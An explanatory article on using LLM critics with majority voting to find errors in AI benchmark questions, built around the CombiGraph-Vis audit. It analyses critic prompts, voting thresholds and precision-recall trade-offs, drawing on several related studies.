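# Using ensembles of LLM critics with majority voting to audit benchmark questions for errors

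## Errors in benchmark questions and the idea of an automated audit

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that developers also use benchmark scores to market new models and that several provisions of the EU AI Act rely on benchmarks. These uses assume that the recorded answers are right, but in many benchmarks some are wrong. A benchmark with thousands of specialised questions costs too much for experts to recheck by hand, so research groups have begun to audit benchmarks with large language models (LLMs), the kind of system that most of these benchmarks measure. The models check each question and flag those that may contain an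 error.

### The parts of an item

An item is one benchmark question with everything stored beside it. A full item has the question text, any answer choices, any images, a reference solution that works out the answer, and an answer key, which is the short answer recorded as correct. *CombiGraph-Vis* (2025), a collection of olympiad problems with an unusually well documented audit, also has a context field for definitions that several questions share, so an error there can make all of them faulty.

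To score a model, a program extracts the final answer from the model's output and compares it with the answer key. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks and found that 81.3% use exact matching for at least part of their scoring. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, gives one point for a correct answer and zero otherwise.

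The reference solution usually plays no part in scoring. In *HLE-Verified*, a corrected edition of the 2,500-question benchmark Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that an error confined to the solution does not change any score. The program that matches answers can also be at fault. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) describe a question from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where the grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". The item itself contains no error, so an audit that reads only the item cannot find the problem.

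### Ways an item can be wrong

The errors that do lie in the item fall into a handful of kinds:

- A misprint that changes the meaning. In a Thai exam question that Truong and colleagues examined, scanning software had apparently turned the Thai numeral seven into the similar-looking three, and the question lost its only correct option.
- A mistranslation. "At least" becomes "at most", to take an example from *CombiGraph-Vis*.
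- A missing figure. Some questions in MedQA, which draws on medical board exams, refer to scans or scatter plots that the dataset does not contain.
- An ambiguous or unsolvable question. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, found an econometrics question about "the VAR model of equation 16" with no equation 16 anywhere in it.
- A wrong reference solution beside a correct key. A proof rests on an inequality that does not hold and still arrives at the right number.
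- A key that contradicts the solution. The solution concludes that the answer is 12 and the database holds 15.
- A key that agrees with a wrong solution. One HLE question asked how often a language model accepts words drafted by an identical copy of itself. The solution argued for a rate below 1 because of small numerical differences between hardware routines, and the key followed it. The correct answer is exactly 1.

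Among the HLE items that failed Zhai and colleagues' initial check, most problem statements were sound, but only about half the answers were, and invalid solutions outnumbered valid ones. Most faulty answers were incorrect rather than incomplete or badly formatted, with the share ranging from 69.4% in chemistry to 97.2% in biology and medicine. An audit that checked only the question text would have missed most of these errors. The results are less clear outside the exact sciences because the reviewers could not determine whether roughly three quarters of the solutions in engineering and the humanities were valid.

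Errors also spread between benchmarks because makers freeze their answer keys at release and later benchmarks copy them, as Land and Bikel (2026) observe in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. They traced faulty keys in newer collections back to GSM8K and other older sets, sometimes across many generated variants of one question. Such reuse is common. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 42.6% of benchmarks reuse data from existing ones. Machine translation adds further errors. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of Icelandic test sets, found clearly better items where people had helped write, translate or check them. In one set made without human involvement, annotators passed fewer than half of the sampled items.

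### What wrong keys do to scores

If 60 of the 1,000 answer keys in a benchmark (6%) are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 94%, because the scoring program rejects the 60 correct answers that differ from the keys. Nobody looking at the score alone can tell those 60 rejected answers from real mistakes. Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, contain errors, counting errors of all kinds. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) examined a range of older benchmarks and, in most of them, attributed more than half of the remaining model failures to faulty labels.

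A lower ceiling does harm mainly when it affects models unequally, because it can then change their ranking. Suppose model A answers 97% of the 940 sound items correctly and model B answers 95%. A scores about 912 points and B scores 893. But if B learned some of the wrong keys in training and gives the keyed answer on 20 of the 60 flawed items, it scores 913 and ranks above A, the more accurate model.

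There is some evidence that models reproduce errors in a benchmark's answer key. Land and Bikel found one reward model (a model trained to grade other models' answers) that agreed with the key on 78% of the items they had identified as mislabelled, compared with 38% for its peers. They could not tell whether the model had seen the benchmark in training or whether its makers had tuned it too closely to tests of this type. There is also evidence against it. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) rescored models on a task that asks which dictionary meaning a word has in a given sentence. On the 211 items whose label had changed, GPT-5.5 gained 190 points and lost 5, whereas a model reciting the old labels would have had a net loss.

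Whether errors change the ranking depends mostly on how far apart the models are. After Zhai and colleagues corrected HLE, the seven models in their main comparison gained between 7.8 and 11.5 percentage points, and their order stayed the same except that a tie broke. Most of the gaps between those models were wide, but the gaps at the top of an older benchmark are tiny. On 1 September 2026, the three best scores in Vals AI's table for *GPQA Diamond*, a set of graduate-level science questions, were 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. The top three in its table for *MMLU Pro*, a harder successor to MMLU, spanned 0.88 points. If 1% of the answer keys were wrong on either benchmark, the errors would affect more questions than the number separating first place from third.

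Published examples of changed rankings need careful interpretation. Gema and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to first on MMLU's virology questions after they removed the flawed ones. But the earlier ranking covers dozens of models and the later one only ten. Among those ten, the model rose from eighth to joint first, which is still a large move. On GSM8K, Truong and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1's rise from third-lowest to second place after the benchmark was revised.

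### Measuring an audit

An audit makes mistakes too, and four terms describe how well it works. The numbers below are invented and describe an audit of the same 1,000 items, 60 of which contain a real error.

| | Real error | No real error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 885 | 900 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that contain a real error (here 60 of 1,000, or 6%). Precision is the share of flagged items that contain a real error (45 of 100, or 45%). Recall, which Truong and colleagues call sensitivity, is the share of faulty items that the audit flags (45 of 60, or 75%). A false positive is a flag on an item with no real error, and this audit produced 55 of them. It wrongly flagged only about 6% of the sound items, but sound items far outnumber faulty ones, so more than half of its flags are false.

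All four numbers depend on what counts as an error, so two audits of the same benchmark can report very different rates even if they agree about every question. Earlier reviewers of GSM8K marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, or just under 9%, but counted only ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. When Truong and colleagues also counted grading faults like the rejected "$7.00", about 30 of the first 100 questions were invalid, and more than 90% of those were grading faults.

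### The CombiGraph-Vis audit

CombiGraph-Vis contains 1,135 problems from the Iranian National Olympiad in Informatics, a school competition that tests discrete mathematics, including graphs, grids, counting and logic puzzles. It includes first-round problems from the 5th to the 34th olympiad and selected second-round sets from five of them. Of the problems, 884 ask for a short answer, 157 are multiple-choice and 94 are yes/no questions. Images accompany 406 problems, a little over a third.

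The exams existed mainly as Persian PDF files. A parsing tool converted them to Markdown, a plain-text format, and an LLM translated the result into English. People separated the images by hand and redrew those that were blurred or contained Persian text. Three critics, each an LLM prompted to look for one kind of problem, then read every item in three independent runs. Another LLM merged the three reports by majority vote and graded how serious the surviving findings were. Every item graded above the lowest severity went on to a second phase, which separated real errors from false alarms, repaired what it could and left the rest for people.

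*CombiGraph-Vis* classifies errors by the stage at which they entered. Conversion errors arise when the parser misreads a page, for example by turning the binomial coefficient "n choose k" into the fraction n/k or dropping a subscript. Translation and annotation errors arise later. Persian runs from right to left, so the list 7, 10, 11 can come out in English as 11, 10, 7. Annotators could also enter a wrong answer key, especially where the official source printed a question mark instead of the correct option and someone had to guess. Original-source errors, such as a wrong constant in the official PDF, predate the dataset.

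How to repair an item depends on whether the error arose in conversion or translation, or was already in the problem the organisers published. The team had a separate copy of the Persian text from the competition's website, and comparing an item with it exposes most conversion and translation errors without any mathematics. If the organisers published the error themselves, the Persian and English texts agree, so someone has to find the flaw in the mathematics.

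Other benchmarks have other sources of error. Many of the wrong labels that Land and Bikel found came from mechanical labelling rules, such as a format check that marks a response as the better one because it meets a length limit. A list of error sources compiled for translated olympiad problems would not include a category for these.

### Reading the answer or solving the question again

These audits use two designs. In the first, a critic reads a question with its solution and answer key and looks for errors. The first phase of CombiGraph-Vis works this way, with critics told to leave the mathematics alone. In the second, a solver answers the question without seeing the key, and a program or a person then compares its answer with the key. Zhai and colleagues had several strong models attempt each HLE question up to eight times and gave the comparison to human experts as one of several pieces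 of evidence.

Some methods use models' answers to help find errors. Truong and colleagues gave an LLM judge the question, the answer key and sample answers from other models, so the judge could notice when a grader rejected correct answers. Land and Bikel collected answers from 114 models and looked for questions on which the stronger models disagreed with the key more often than the weaker ones did. They did not ask any model to look for errors.

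The two designs catch different errors. A critic can notice without any mathematical skill that the solution's 12 does not match the recorded 15. The same comparison misses the error in the HLE question about the two identical models, because the solution and key both give a rate below 1. A competent solver answers "exactly 1" and exposes the error in the key. If "at least" has become "at most" in translation, a solver will probably disagree with the key, but the disagreement does not show where the fault is or rule out a mistake by the solver. A critic with the Persian text beside the English can point to the wrong word. When a faulty proof ends in the right number, the solver agrees with the key and the item passes, so the error can be found only by reading the proof line by line.

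## What each specialised critic reads and is told to flag

The appendix of *CombiGraph-Vis* includes the full prompts for its three critics. Each critic returns a short report with a summary, its findings, their categories and a severity score from 1 (no issues) to 5. The prompts differ in what the critic reads, which errors count and how much evidence a finding needs.

### The typo and clarity critic

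This critic works as a proofreader. Its prompt contains the problem, the answer choices, the English solution, a Persian version of the solution, any shared context and the code of any SVG images. SVG stores drawings as text, so the critic can read a diagram's labels, but it may not look at the picture itself. The prompt does not include the answer key.

The critic must flag typos, grammatical errors and mistranslations, but only if they change the mathematical meaning. A typo counts if it turns "≠" into "=" or moves a decimal point. A misplaced "only" counts if it changes what the sentence requires. Examples of mistranslation include swapping "at least" with "at most" and omitting "distinct".

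The prompt also instructs the critic to ignore awkward phrasing, harmless grammar slips and labels that the solution introduces for convenience. The critic must not check whether the solution belongs to the problem, because another critic does that. It also must not solve the problem or check the reasoning or final answer. It should flag an error only if the error would stop a reasonably skilled person from understanding and solving the problem.

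For every finding, the critic must quote the exact words and explain in one line how they change the meaning. When it is unsure, it must note the ambiguity and give a severity of at most 2, and it must not call the error fatal. An uncertain finding can still send the item to the second phase if the vote upholds it.

### The logical soundness critic

*CombiGraph-Vis* describes this critic in two incompatible ways. In the appendix's list of definitions, the critic checks "step-by-step reasoning and computations" and finds problems such as an unjustified inequality or an omitted case in a count. But the printed prompt tells the critic not to assess whether the solution is correct, judge the method or ask whether anything is missing.

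The prompt limits the critic to checking whether the solution addresses the stated problem and whether it says outright that the original problem was wrong or was changed during the exam.

The paper does not reconcile the two descriptions. The output format of the aggregator, which merges the runs, fits the prompt because it has categories for mismatches, typos and lack of clarity, but none for faulty reasoning. However, the paper also reports that some flags came from misreadings of brief official solutions, as one would expect if the critic did judge the reasoning. The team may have used more than one version of the prompt. The rest of this section follows the printed version.

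To decide whether a solution belongs to another problem, the critic looks for five signs:

- The solution is about a different area of mathematics.
- It answers a different type of question, such as a calculation where the problem asks for a proof.
- It starts from inputs that have no connection with the problem.
- Its final answer is a different kind of object from the one the problem asks for.
- It assumes constraints that contradict the problem.

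The critic must find at least two independent signs before it declares a mismatch, and must support each with quotations from the text. If it finds only one, or the evidence is weak, it must answer "same problem" and note its doubts. It must not count as a sign that the solution introduces its own symbols, uses an unexpected method or contains numbers that someone could plausibly derive from the given ones. Official olympiad solutions are very short, so these features are common in sound items.

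The scoring instructions are less clear. The severity scale assigns a 3 to a solution with one credible sign of mismatch, but the rule for uncertain cases caps the score at 2. Two runs could therefore follow the prompt, find the same sign and return different scores.

### The final-answer critic

This critic compares the final answer in the English solution with the answer key, which the database stores in two fields as the number of the correct option and the answer value. In one example from the prompt, the solution to a yes/no question proves "yes" but the database records "no". The critic must report the answer it extracted, the recorded answer and any difference between them, but it doesn't have to include quotations.

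The prompt uses its severity scale in place of a list of exclusions or a separate rule for doubtful cases. A 2 means a small ambiguity where the answers probably agree, and a 3 means a partial mismatch.

Unlike the other two critics, this one may use the item's images, but only to understand text that refers to them. The images have little effect on the verdict because the aggregator ignores claims based on them, so a wrong or misleading figure can easily pass the first phase.

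### Three critics in one conversation

The pseudocode in *CombiGraph-Vis* shows three separate calls, each of which receives only the item. But the prompts for the logic and final-answer critics omit the item and tell the critic to find it in the earlier messages of the conversation. According to the logic critic's prompt, those messages include any typo analysis. So within one run, the later critics can read what an earlier one reported.

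Because the critics share a history, one that already knows about a mistranslated word can recognise the resulting contradiction as a translation error. But if the first critic is wrong, the others may build on its mistake. *CombiGraph-Vis* does not measure either effect, but *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests models that compare two responses on several criteria, provides related evidence. A model was more likely to favour the same response on every criterion when it judged them all in one call than when it judged each in a separate call. The CombiGraph-Vis critics fall somewhere between those two arrangements, since they have separate prompts but a shared history. The three runs are independent, so a mistake that spreads within one run need not appear in the others.

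### A toy item

An invented item shows how the prompts work together. The Persian original asks how many subsets of {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} have at most two elements. The solution counts the empty set, the six sets with one element and the "6 choose 2" = 15 pairs, which makes 1 + 6 + 15 = 22. Three errors then enter the item:

- The parser turns the binomial coefficient into a fraction, so the solution reads 1 + 6 + 6/2 = 22.
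- The translator writes "at least two elements" in the English problem, while the English solution still says "at most two".
- An annotator types 32 into the answer field.

| Error | Typo critic | Logic critic | Final-answer critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6/2 for "6 choose 2" | May miss it | Must not judge calculations | Reads only the result, 22 |
| "At least" for "at most" | Flags it | Finds one sign and answers "same problem" | Outside its task |
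| 32 for 22 | Has no answer key | Outside its task | Flags it |

The mistranslation is easy to find because the English problem and solution contradict each other, and the typo critic can quote both phrases. The logic critic finds the same contradiction, but the area of mathematics, the inputs, the type of question and the type of answer all match. With only one sign that the solution belongs to a different problem, it must answer "same problem". That answer is correct here, since the solution does belong to the problem and only one word is wrong.

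The fraction is harder for the typo critic to catch. Anyone who does the arithmetic can see the error, because 1 + 6 + 6/2 is 10, but the typo critic may not check the mathematics. It can compare the English solution with the Persian one, but in the prompts for the audit's second phase, "Persian solution" means the text that the parser produced, and the parser made this error. If the first phase uses the term in the same way, both versions contain the fraction and comparing them won't reveal the error. The separate Persian text from the competition's website would have the correct coefficient. The pseudocode lists that text among the first phase's inputs, but the typo critic's prompt has no place for it. The critic may still flag the fraction because it looks odd in a count of pairs.

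Now suppose the text is clean but the organisers made a mistake. The question correctly asks for subsets with at most two elements, but the official solution omits the empty set and gives 6 + 15 = 21. The answer key is also 21.

All three critics pass an item that gives its answer as 21 when the correct answer is 22. The typo critic finds nothing wrong with the wording. The logic critic reads a solution to the right problem and may not check whether it is complete. The final-answer critic compares 21 with 21 and reports that they are consistent.

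More runs would not help, because a vote can only keep or discard findings that some critic has made. The second phase examines the mathematics of some solutions, but it receives only flagged items, and no critic has flagged this one. The appendix lists an omitted case as one of its two examples of what the logic critic should find, so a critic that followed that definition could have caught this error, but the prompt requires the critic to let it through. To find the error reliably, an audit needs a stage that solves the question without seeing the answer key.

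### Why the prompts are so narrow

The team divided the work because errors from conversion, from translation and annotation, and from the original source showed different patterns. However, the prompts divide it by what each critic has to compare. One compares wording and translation, another compares the solution with the problem, and the third compares the solution with the key. The critics therefore don't match the error sources one to one. The typo critic covers conversion and translation, the final-answer critic catches some annotation errors, and no critic looks for a mathematical mistake in the official solution.

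Exclusions keep the critics from reporting the same problem several times. They also address LLM reviewers' well-documented tendency to flag too much. In *Harnessing MPI mutations for AI error detection*, Auville, de Oliveira Castro and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether short parallel programs contained a bug. With a simple general prompt, the model caught 97.7% of the faulty programs but also flagged 54.8% of the correct ones.

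Judgements about mathematics seem especially unreliable. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on scientific papers with no deliberately added errors and checked the flags they raised. Among the stronger systems, 30% of the flags about mathematics were false on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. This is a good reason not to have critics check the mathematics, although it means that the item with the answer 21 passes.

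A narrow prompt can also make over-flagging worse. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested three prompts for a judge that looks for errors in written chains of reasoning. Replacing a generic prompt with one that listed the types of error raised the detection of omissions by 48 percentage points without adding false positives. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions gained another 11 points, but the judge then flagged 50% of sound chains, up from 20%. It also became worse at finding contradictions and invented facts, apparently because it was too quick to report omissions.

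The exclusions and the two-sign rule are meant to control this risk. *CombiGraph-Vis* gives no results for its critics without these rules, so the rules' effect is unknown. The team still saw a high rate of false positives with them in place.

### One verifier with several tasks

A single critic can also check for several kinds of error at once. Schmidt (2026), in *ActuBench*, uses one for a system that writes new exam questions for actuaries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafts a question, and OpenAI's o3 checks it. The verifier reads the learning objective, notes summarised from Wikipedia, the question, the proposed answer and the reasoning behind it. In one call, it checks for three problems:

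- Ambiguity, where another reading of the question would make another answer defensible.
- Factual error, where the answer conflicts with the notes.
- Underspecification, where the question leaves out a necessary assumption.

The appendix adds a fourth, a question whose difficulty doesn't match the target. The same verifier later checks the wrong options in a separate call, for instance whether one is accidentally correct. When a question fails, the drafting model can try once to repair it.

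Unlike the CombiGraph-Vis critics, this verifier is allowed to reject an answer as wrong. It could catch a wrong answer that agrees with its explanation if the Wikipedia notes contradict the answer. But it sees the answer and the explanation before it judges, and the notes will rarely contain the result of a particular calculation.

The verifier flagged roughly three in five drafts. About three quarters of those passed after one repair, and around one in six of all items still had a flag. Schmidt does not report how many of the flags were correct. Schmidt says the verifier flagged many more drafts than the drafting model did when it checked its own work in early experiments, but gives no figures. The higher rate could mean more real errors found or more false alarms. The comparison also doesn't show whether several specialised prompts would have done better than one, because it only tests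 the use of a second model.

### Specialists for parallel programs

Auville and colleagues built a pipeline that combines both designs. Their subject is MPI, a standard that lets the parts of a program running on many processors exchange messages. Programmers can misuse it in many ways, such as by making two processes wait for each other forever.

An LLM with a general prompt, called the manager, first reads the program and lists the types of error the program might contain. It can also say the program may be correct. Only the specialists for those types then read the program, along with the manager's reasoning. Their prompts describe the manager as "paranoid" and tell them to assume the program is correct unless the evidence is irrefutable. If no specialist confirms an error, the pipeline declares the program correct. If several specialists confirm different errors, or if one confirms an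 error and the manager was unsure, a judge decides.

The team added the manager because the specialists did badly alone. Each was good at finding its own type of error but also mistook other types for its own. However, an error that the manager misses never reaches the right specialist, and each later stage misses more. For one common type, in which processes disagree about the parameters of a shared operation, the manager flagged the right error as possible in 98.0% of cases. The specialist confirmed it in 77.9%, and the final verdict was right in 73.7%.

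Auville and colleagues report results for both the pipeline and a single prompt on a collection of about 2,000 short test programs, but they do not directly compare the two. The last figure in the table follows from their finding that the pipeline recognised 60.4% of the correct programs.

| Method, all with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Faulty programs caught | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One general prompt, first version | 97.7% | 54.8% |
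| One general prompt, told to be sceptical | 75.1% | 4.8% |
| Manager, specialists and judge | 87.6% | 39.6% |

If the only question is whether a program contains a bug, these results do not favour the specialists. The sceptical general prompt misses more bugs than the pipeline but raises far fewer false alarms, which matters for benchmarks because most items are sound. At these rates, an audit of 1,000 items with 60 real errors would give about 45 correct flags and 45 false ones with the sceptical prompt, and about 53 correct flags and 372 false ones with the pipeline. Rates from MPI programs may not carry over to exam questions, and the team had tuned its sceptical prompts using the same test programs. Unlike the general prompt, the pipeline also names the type of error, and its verdict was right for 73.9% of the programs.

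Careful wording also made a large difference to a specialised critic. For programs with invalid parameters, rewriting its prompt raised accuracy from 84.8% to 93.6% and cut false alarms from 18.1% to 4.3%, but recall fell from 93.6% to 87.0%.

### Several special prompts against one general prompt

To measure the gain from specialisation, one would run the same model on items with known errors, first with all the instructions in one prompt and then with them split across several, using the same number of calls each time. *CombiGraph-Vis*, Schmidt, and Auville and colleagues did not run this test. The closest comparison is in Zubeldia and colleagues' study of AI reviewers.

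One study inserted 357 errors into 30 recent papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. The study's own reviewer, Skepthical, has four specialised modules for citations, mathematics, numbers and general issues. For comparison, the study gave single models a 978-line prompt that combined the modules' instructions, with some changes for models that had no tools. GPT-5.5 did best among the single models. The study also tried a shorter version of the prompt.

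| Errors found | Four specialised modules | GPT-5.5, one long prompt | GPT-5.5, one shorter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 70.6% | 61.3% | 68.9% |
| Machine learning | 76.7% | 81.1% | 76.1% |

The specialists had a statistically significant lead only over GPT-5.5 with the long prompt, and only in astrophysics. Most of that lead came from citations, where the specialists found 46.7% of the errors and GPT-5.5 found 18.2%. The citation module opens and reads the cited paper, which the single model could not do. On mathematics and numbers, the specialists and GPT-5.5 were within two points of each other. On machine-learning papers, 4.0% of the specialists' flags were false, compared with 13% for GPT-5.5 with the long prompt.

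Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that even this comparison is unequal, because Skepthical uses models from three companies and makes more calls. Skepthical's advantage in astrophysics seems to come mainly from giving a critic something useful to read. For the fraction in the toy item, the equivalent would be giving the typo critic the Persian text from the competition's website, which would probably help more than dividing the prompts further.

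*AUDITFLOW* (2026) checks financial reports with two specialised auditors and measures how much accuracy drops when one is removed. With GPT-6.1 Sol, accuracy fell by 4.67 points without the forensic auditor and by 12.67 without the compliance auditor. With Claude Sonnet, the losses were 0.33 and 19.00 points. In a sample of 300 cases, 0.33 points is a single case, so the forensic auditor was almost redundant with Claude Sonnet. Removing an auditor shows how much its work contributes, but not whether one prompt could have done both jobs equally well.

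In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) looked for a single defect in coding benchmarks: tests that reject correct solutions. They replaced their detailed prompt with one paragraph and kept the same two models. The share of known faulty tasks that both models flagged fell from 81% to 72%, and false flags rose from 3% to 6% of the sound tasks. Almost all of the loss in recall came from one model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Both prompts were equally specialised, so the detailed prompt did better because of its definitions, examples and rules for borderline cases. A general prompt can include these too. When Zubeldia and colleagues replaced a one-sentence request for a referee report with the 978-line prompt, the share of the astrophysics errors that Claude Opus 4.7 found rose from 36.7% to 53.3%.

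Some benchmark audits have deliberately kept everything in one prompt. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built BenchGuard to audit tasks that consist of instructions, a reference program, a grading script and a software environment. One LLM call checks all four in turn and then merges findings that a single repair would fix. They did this because many errors are mismatches between parts. In one task, the instructions named one data file and the reference program opened another, although each part looked fine by itself.

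*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) also used one auditor with one set of criteria, for 168 benchmarks. The team compared it with BenchGuard on 24 known issues in a biology benchmark, using the same model for both. Their auditor, which can open files and run commands, identified 15 of the issues exactly, and BenchGuard identified 13. Auditors with general prompts can therefore find more than half of the known errors in a difficult benchmark, but neither team tried specialised critics on the same tasks.

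The argument about errors between parts applies less to the CombiGraph-Vis critics, because they divide the work by type of error rather than by part of the item. The exception is the typo critic, which is not given the answer key.

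## How repeated runs are merged by vote

A language model's output varies between calls, so a critic that reads the same item twice may report an error only once, or raise a false alarm in only one reading. The CombiGraph-Vis audit therefore runs all three critics repeatedly and keeps only the findings that appear in most runs. This removes many random false alarms, but it can also discard real errors that the critics find only occasionally. Voting also cannot filter out a mistake that the critics make in every run.

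### From three runs to one verdict

The pseudocode in *CombiGraph-Vis* processes each item as follows:

1. The three critics read the item, and the program collects their reports into one combined report.
2. The program repeats this until it has three combined reports.
3. It joins the three reports into a single text.
4. The aggregator, which is another LLM, reads this text and returns one verdict.

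This takes at least ten model calls per item, or more than 11,000 for the 1,135 problems.

The aggregator's prompt defines the voting procedure. The aggregator must list every distinct issue in the reports and group those that mean the same thing. It then counts how many reports include each issue, checks the claim against words quoted from the problem or solution, and labels it validated, refuted or inconclusive. A finding is kept if it is validated and appears in at least half of the N reports (⌈N/2⌉). The aggregator also gives each kept finding a location, a category and a severity. If it cannot validate any claim from direct quotations, it must report that the item has no issues.

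The language model groups and counts the findings as it reads, without any code, and it can make mistakes at either step. Suppose one run reports that "at least" contradicts the solution and another reports that the problem asks for the wrong subsets. These are the same error, but an aggregator that treats them as two will find one supporting report for each and discard both. It can also merge two different complaints about the same sentence and count more support than either one has. The output format has no field for the number of supporting reports, so nobody can check the count from the structured result.

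The check of quotations has limits too. In the pseudocode, the aggregator receives the joined reports but not the item, so it can judge whether a quotation supports a claim but not whether the critic copied the words correctly, unless the conversation also contains the item. The aggregator must also discard claims without quoted evidence, but the final-answer critic does not have to quote anything. If that critic correctly reports a wrong key in its own words, the finding could be lost.

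### Which reports count

The threshold of ⌈N/2⌉ reports is an ordinary majority when N is odd, so with three reports a finding needs two. With four reports it also needs only two, so a tie is enough. With two reports, the formula would accept a finding that only one raises, but the aggregator has a separate instruction to discard such findings.

The larger problem is that N is ambiguous. The prompt defines it as the number of "critic reports", which could mean the three runs or the nine individual reports, since each run contains reports from three critics. If the aggregator counts nine, the threshold rises to five.

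The subsets item from the previous section shows the difference. It had a mistranslation, a wrong answer key and a binomial coefficient that the parser had turned into a fraction. Suppose the typo and logic critics both flag the mistranslation in every run, and the final-answer critic flags the wrong key in every run. Suppose also that the typo critic flags the fraction in one run and wrongly flags the word "pairs" in one run.

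| Finding | Runs | Single-critic reports | Kept if N = 3 | Kept if N = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "At least" for "at most" | 3 | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| 32 for 22 in the answer key | 3 | 3 | Yes | No |
| 6/2 for "6 choose 2" | 1 | 1 | No | No |
| False complaint about "pairs" | 1 | 1 | No | No |

If the vote is taken over all nine reports, the wrong key is dropped even though the final-answer critic found it in every run. Only that critic compares the solution with the key, so the finding can get at most three votes, and a majority requires five. Pooling the votes would therefore prevent the audit from reporting the errors that each critic specialises in.

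The aggregator probably counted three runs, rather than nine reports, in most cases. The team noticed that many items graded as having "major issues" contained only minor typos. The typo critic checks for typos and supplies at most three of the nine reports, so these findings would rarely have met a threshold of five. But the later critics can read the typo report and may have repeated some of its findings. A language model may also interpret the instruction differently from one item to the next. Using a program to count the runs would remove the doubt, even if a model still did the grouping.

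### What a vote does to independent runs

Suppose three runs are independent and each reports a particular finding with probability p. All three report it with probability p³, and exactly two report it with probability 3p²(1 − p). A two-out-of-three vote therefore keeps the finding with probability 3p² − 2p³.

With three independent runs, a majority vote lowers the chance of flagging an item if that chance is below one half in a single run, and raises it if it is above one half. If one run falsely flags 10% of sound items, the vote reduces the rate to 2.8%. If one run finds 70% of the real errors, recall rises to 78.4%. But if one run finds only 40% of them, recall falls to 35.2%, because the vote discards errors that only one of the three runs finds.

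In the hypothetical audit of 1,000 items with 60 real errors, a single run with 70% recall and a 10% false-flag rate produces 42 correct flags and 94 false ones. Voting raises the correct flags to 47 and cuts the false ones to 26. If recall is only 40%, voting cuts the false flags by the same amount but also reduces the correct ones from 24 to 21.

Under a stricter vote, a single run must find an error more often for voting to improve recall. An audit of MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark of medical calculations, required four of five runs to agree. If a single run reports a finding with probability p, the finding survives this rule with probability 5p⁴ − 4p⁵. The rule cuts a false-flag rate of 30% to 3.1%, but it also cuts a recall of 70% to 52.8%. It raises recall only for errors that a single run finds more than about 87% of the time.

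| Rate in one run | Any of three | Two of three | Two of four | Four of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.271 | 0.028 | 0.052 | 0.0005 |
| 0.30 | 0.657 | 0.216 | 0.348 | 0.031 |
| 0.40 | 0.784 | 0.352 | 0.525 | 0.087 |
| 0.70 | 0.973 | 0.784 | 0.916 | 0.528 |

Accepting a tie, as in the column for two of four, nearly doubles the false flags that survive the vote when each run has a false-flag rate of 10%, but it raises a recall of 40% instead of lowering it. Keeping anything that even one run reports increases both false flags and recall the most.

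The best voting rule depends on what happens to the flags afterwards. A benchmark's makers need a strict vote if they delete every flagged item, but they can use a lenient one if another stage checks the flags. CombiGraph-Vis had such a stage and deliberately sent it even mildly suspicious items to miss fewer errors. However, the vote came first and had already removed everything that only one run noticed, which works against that aim when errors are hard to see.

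The result also depends on whether the runs vote on individual findings or on whole items. Suppose each of three runs independently raises one false finding on 10% of sound items, and the finding is equally likely to be any of five. A majority vote on whether the item is faulty flags 2.8% of sound items. A vote on each finding flags about 0.6%, because two runs rarely raise the same false one. CombiGraph-Vis votes on findings, which suits false alarms scattered in this way. However, this method can miss items with several real errors. If each run finds a different error, all three runs judge the item faulty, but no single finding gets a majority and the item passes.

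### When every run misreads the same item

These calculations assume that a model is equally likely to falsely flag any sound item, but in practice the likelihood varies between items. A very short official solution or unusual notation can mislead a model on nearly every run, while a plainly worded problem almost never does.

Suppose that 10% of sound items each have a 0.9 probability of being falsely flagged in a single run, and the other 90% each have a probability of 0.033. The average rate is 0.12. If every item had that rate, a two-out-of-three vote would reduce it to 0.04, but here the vote reduces it only to 0.10. Among the 940 sound items in the invented audit, a single run raises about 113 false flags and the vote leaves 94, compared with 37 if every item had the same rate.

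Nearly all of the remaining 94 false flags come from the misleading tenth of items. On those items, the vote raises the probability of a false flag from 0.9 to 0.97. On the rest, it cuts the rate from 3.3% to 0.3%. Even a vote over a hundred runs would leave about 94 false flags, because most runs are wrong on each misleading item.

The same thing happens to recall. Suppose 36 of the 60 real errors are easy, and each run finds one with probability 0.95, while the other 24 are hard, and each run finds one with probability 0.10. One run finds about 37 errors, and the vote finds about the same number. If every error were equally hard to find, the vote would raise the number from about 37 to about 40.

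The runs in these examples do not influence each other, but in each one the same model reads the same text with the same prompt. Repeating the run therefore shows which verdict the model gives most often, and that verdict can be wrong. Many flags in *CombiGraph-Vis* were false even after the vote, which fits this pattern. Some of the misreadings arose because the official solutions were brief, and every run would see the same brief solutions. The paper gives no counts from before the vote, so the number of false alarms the vote removed is unknown.

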